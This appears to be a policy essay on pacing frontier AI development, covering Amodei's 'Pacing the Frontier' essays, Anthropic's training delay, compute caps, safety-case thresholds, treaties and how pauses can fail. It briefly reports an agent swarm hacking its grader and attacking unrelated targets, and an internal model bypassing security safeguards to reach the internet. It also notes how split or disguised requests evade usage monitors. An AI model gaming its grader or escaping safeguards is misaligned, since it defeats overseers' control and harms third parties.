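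MacAskill's Forethought note proposes rules for training as well as use. Above a certain amount of computing power, only an international project could train AI meant to automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, under close inspection. Governments would pay for what he calls "artificial wisdom", such as forecasting, policy advice and help with negotiations. He hopes for systems that are superhuman only in those fields, just as today's best chess programs are superhuman only at chess.

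Chess is an unusually easy case because a chess program only needs to know chess. A system that gives good policy advice has to understand economics, technology, law and people, so it may be able to do much else besides. MacAskill acknowledges that someone might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things. When a reader asked how regulators could draw a clear line around AI research, he argued that they needn't define it exactly, just as the law punishes financial fraud without listing every form. That seems plausible for a handful of companies running huge training projects, but much less so for thousands of people adapting finished models.

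A single developer with no close rivals could control the order of uses more easily. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives this as one reason for giving such a project at least a short monopoly. The project could speed up uses with little commercial or military value and ban the most dangerous ones. But a monopoly would also concentrate power, so the paper proposes that no single country should control the result.

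A developer without a monopoly can still monitor how people use its system. Suppose a monitor recognises one in 20 of the requests that belong to a forbidden project. A project that takes 100 requests then has a 99% chance of setting off at least one alarm, while one that takes a single request has a 5% chance. Monitoring is therefore better at catching long projects, such as AI research or planning a coup, than brief ones, such as exploiting a known software flaw. This calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being recognised. Someone who learned to make every step look like ordinary programming, or spread the work over many accounts, could escape notice for much longer.

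The developer can control which uses come first only while users access the model through the developer's computers. Publishing the weights would make every use available at once, including those meant to wait.

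## Who should have the power to slow deployment down?

A developer that keeps its models on its own computers can hold back the next one whenever it chooses. A government can make every developer in its territory wait, and states acting by treaty could make almost everyone wait. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed training, and officials in Washington had restricted several models without a law written for the purpose. A treaty limiting AI development had been written but not put into effect.

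### When a company slows itself down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

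Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Now that models are worth studying, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, leading developers would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

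*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both responded favourably. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how smart superintelligence can get. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both support a limit, but Altman and Brockman emphasise how capable AI becomes, while Amodei emphasises how fast it gets there.

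*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared the same day and described what Anthropic was doing on its own. The company had taken four measures, which are easy to confuse. For instance, the six-week delay applies to training, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by treating it as a pause in releasing a model.

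| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models | January at the earliest, instead of November, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, have improved |
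| Limited in-house use | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Anthropic has tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| 14-day trial | Use of each model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training, though the wait may grow longer |

Anthropic says no incident prompted the training delay. According to Lotz, OpenAI's delay in September followed an incident in which an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

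Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards work, and that dozens had already moved. If they stay in those roles, Anthropic's capability research could slow for much longer than six weeks.

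Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait to start the training run, so the company can lose six weeks to its rivals without giving the world six more weeks to prepare. The delay will be worth more if Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal.

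The 14-day trial would have a larger effect if Anthropic continued it as AI took over more of the research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effects can add up because the wait applies to every new generation.

### Who checks the company?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

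Embedded evaluators could settle such questions because they work inside the company and can see more than its published reports. Anthropic has given this kind of access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Redactions can still hide a lot, as they did in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

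Karpf doubts that evaluators can do their job without the force of law. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth as much may soon apply for one. If Anthropic's funders match those salaries, the evaluators won't be independent. Karpf thinks the evaluators will probably resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, more than modern bank supervisors.

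A regulator could deal with part of this by charging developers a fee, hiring the evaluators itself and barring them for, say, two years from working for any company they had inspected. In his November essay, Amodei also moved towards Karpf's position on enforcement by calling for a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

Karpf also complains that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require. That may be true, but a rule that helps Anthropic can still make its rivals safer. The more serious problem is that Anthropic can revise its own rules when they become inconvenient. It dropped an earlier commitment to pause, and it can end the present delay without outside approval.

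Amodei argues that good conduct spreads through a "race to the top". When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. He concedes that this effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a poor trade because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to higher standards. He also thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

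Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading proves little, and investors might react differently to a year's delay, but the rise does weaken the excuse that shareholders would never allow a short one.

### Blocking dangerous models or limiting research

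Amodei now wants Congress to require leading developers to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it in-house. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check that safety measures worked as described. The government could block training, in-house use, or commercial release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

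The law could slow progress in two main ways. It could set capability thresholds and require any company whose model reached one to show that its safety and security had improved to match. If the company couldn't, the government would block further training or deployment. Alternatively, the law could cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

Amodei is open to both thresholds and caps but prefers thresholds because, as Johnson reports, they give companies a reason to build safer technology. Under a threshold, a developer that solves its safety problems quickly can go ahead, while a cap holds back all companies, however careful they are. Amodei suggests that new legislation could let an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

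*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Suppose an agency takes four months to test a model, hear the company's case and issue an order, while some dangerous ability doubles every four months. By the time the order arrives, the developer may have a system twice as capable as the one tested. If AI has sped up research so that the ability doubles every two months, the system may be four times as capable. The agency would therefore have to set its threshold far below the level officials fear.

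Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Regulators would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them for approval, and they might approve dangerous systems. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence on today's models support this worry. Blocking a model also doesn't stop a spy from stealing the methods used to build it.

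A cap doesn't depend on anyone proving that a particular model is dangerous. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies record what they use their chips for, publish the totals and let an independent auditor verify them. The law would then require them to shift chips away from capability research. In one example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Companies would develop new capabilities more slowly but could sell more access to their existing models.

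Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

The audit is the weak point, because a company could label capability research as safety work or hide it among tasks for customers. In the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21% for capability research, two-fifths more than the law allowed. It would still move much more slowly than it would at 64%.

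Amodei's fourth proposal, a legal version of the 14-day trial, falls between a threshold and a cap. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, but a company would avoid much of the wait if it could describe a new model as a minor update.

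Congress could combine these methods. A waiting period and a cap would slow research from the day they took effect, and the power to block a model would cover dangers serious enough to justify a longer stop. The waiting period would end by itself, and a blocked company could resume once it had satisfied the regulator. But a cap has no natural end, so the law should give it an expiry date or require Congress to vote on it again after a year or two.

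### What American governments can do already

State laws such as California's and New York's mostly give officials information. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties could alert a state to a dangerous system, but would not by themselves let the state stop it.

Federal officials went further in practice in June 2026, when their orders and requests to Anthropic and OpenAI showed that the government can act within hours. But those interventions restricted access to finished models, not the training of new ones, and companies had no published standard to meet.

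Anthropic's own policy framework, also from June, asks Congress to give the government a clearer power to block or delay deployments that pose a catastrophic risk. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Independent experts would have to test those models. Amodei also wants the law to include specific safeguards against misuse of this power.

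He also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas. This would matter most if federal officials could stop a dangerous system but refused to, because a state as large as California could still put pressure on the company. But a developer might have to satisfy several regulators who disagree about the same evidence.

### The case for a treaty

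If one country slows deployment, foreign developers remain free to continue. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects stopping development entirely, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about that.

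Lifland accepts the point about China but draws a different conclusion. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, so no American lead is long enough and an international agreement is necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

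Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, proposing, in Bostrom's summary, that nations enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure to support it and research into better algorithms. They argue that if any superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, no country gains by building it first, so both the United States and China have a selfish reason to stop. But a government that put the risk at 10% might still prefer to run that risk itself rather than let its rival do so.

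The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted an agreement along these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research, while people kept the safe AI applications they already had. The halt would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. Because the parties wouldn't trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how they were used.

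Chips are the easiest part to verify. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a forum essay, points out that frontier AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a lot of leverage. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer would need about 3,200 chips running for 90 days to reach the limit. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a site that size.

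Better algorithms would make the treaty much harder to enforce. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a developer would need only about 360 chips after two years and 40 after four. The treaty would then have to lower its limit every year or restrict research into algorithms, as MIRI proposes. But inspectors would find such research far harder to detect than chips in a data centre. A chip-based treaty might therefore work well for a few years and then become steadily less reliable, unless states accepted very intrusive inspections.

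Some governments are trying something much more modest. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Both the compact and the hotline for AI incidents that Washington is setting up with Beijing could get rivals used to sharing information. But principles like these wouldn't require a country to stop a training run, and a state could endorse human oversight while building as fast as before.

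Governments can slow AI down before they agree on a treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. If they're right, a year of American restraint would shrink the American lead by less than a year. The United States could use that time to test its inspection methods on its own companies before asking China to accept them.

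### How slowing down can backfire

Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. He worries about badly chosen conditions, endless postponement and dangerous weaker systems. The table groups these with other possible failures by how they would happen.

| What goes wrong | Who is most exposed | What would reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A pause comes too early, nothing bad happens, and people dismiss the next warning | Companies and governments acting on weak evidence | State what the pause is for, and publish what researchers learned from it |
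| A pause comes too late to prevent the harm | Governments that wait for a threshold, and states that have yet to agree on a treaty | Set thresholds well below the danger, and use automatic waiting periods |
| Only careful developers stop | A company acting alone, and to a lesser extent a single country | Promise to pause if rivals do, and inspect them |
| Danger builds up through overhang, theft or the continued use of risky systems | States bound by a long treaty | Restart gradually, protect the weights and limit the use of existing systems as well as training |
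| The pause never ends | Governments and treaty members | Set an expiry date, and vote on any extension |
| Officials favour friendly companies or use the emergency to gain power | Governments, and any powerful international agency | Publish the criteria, allow appeals to courts and divide authority |

Some of these remedies conflict. An expiry date makes a permanent halt less likely, but a reckless developer would also know how long it has to wait. If a treaty lapsed automatically after five years, one country could obey it while stockpiling chips for the day it ended. A better treaty would make parties reduce their stockpiles before it expired, or limit how fast training could grow afterwards.

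A pause by one company is less likely to become permanent, because rivals and shareholders will press it to resume, but that pressure also makes the pause more likely to end too soon. A halt under a treaty may instead last too long, because a country that benefits from it could refuse every proposal to end it. Giving the United States and China each a veto over restarting would protect people from a rash decision, but it would also let either government withhold the benefits of AI from the whole world.

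wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that even a short pause might last a very long time. On this view, recent progress depends heavily on investors' enthusiasm, and a pause would probably destroy it. Slow improvements in hardware would then be all that was left. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

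In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

Grace is probably right about a pause of a year or two. Investors could lose a lot of money and still come back later, because the models, the research and the demand for them would all remain. But a large enough risk of a permanent halt would change the decision. In the earlier example, a two-year pause raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 57%. If never launching is as bad as extinction, as wolajacy might suppose, that pause is worthwhile unless it has more than about a 12% chance of becoming permanent. A treaty without an end date could plausibly exceed that threshold, while a 90-day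 waiting period almost certainly wouldn't.

### A brake that nobody uses

People with the power to slow deployment may also be unwilling to use it. Company leaders fear their rivals, officials fear blame for lost growth or a lost lead over China, and treaty members may prefer not to accuse a powerful country of cheating. Political institutions can also be slow to act. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. An agency could have legal authority to block a model and still be debating the evidence when the company starts using it.

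Suppose a dangerous model has a 60% chance of failing its tests. If it fails, there is a 70% chance that the agency will accept the result over the company's objections, and then a 70% chance that political leaders will let the agency's order to stop the model stand. The government would stop the model only about 29% of the time. Better tests alone wouldn't solve this, because even perfect ones would raise the figure only to 49%.

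Changing what happens when officials can't agree would help more. The model stays off if the company needs permission to continue, but the company can go ahead if the agency has to prove danger first. Requiring permission for everything would be oppressive, so governments could require it only for the few steps that are hardest to reverse, such as publishing the weights of a system far more capable than existing ones or letting it direct AI research without supervision.

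Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI down eventually, perhaps after a serious accident, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. Governments could start practising now. An agency might rehearse an emergency with a real company once a year, from the first warning to the order to stop, and have embedded evaluators time how long the system takes to shut down.
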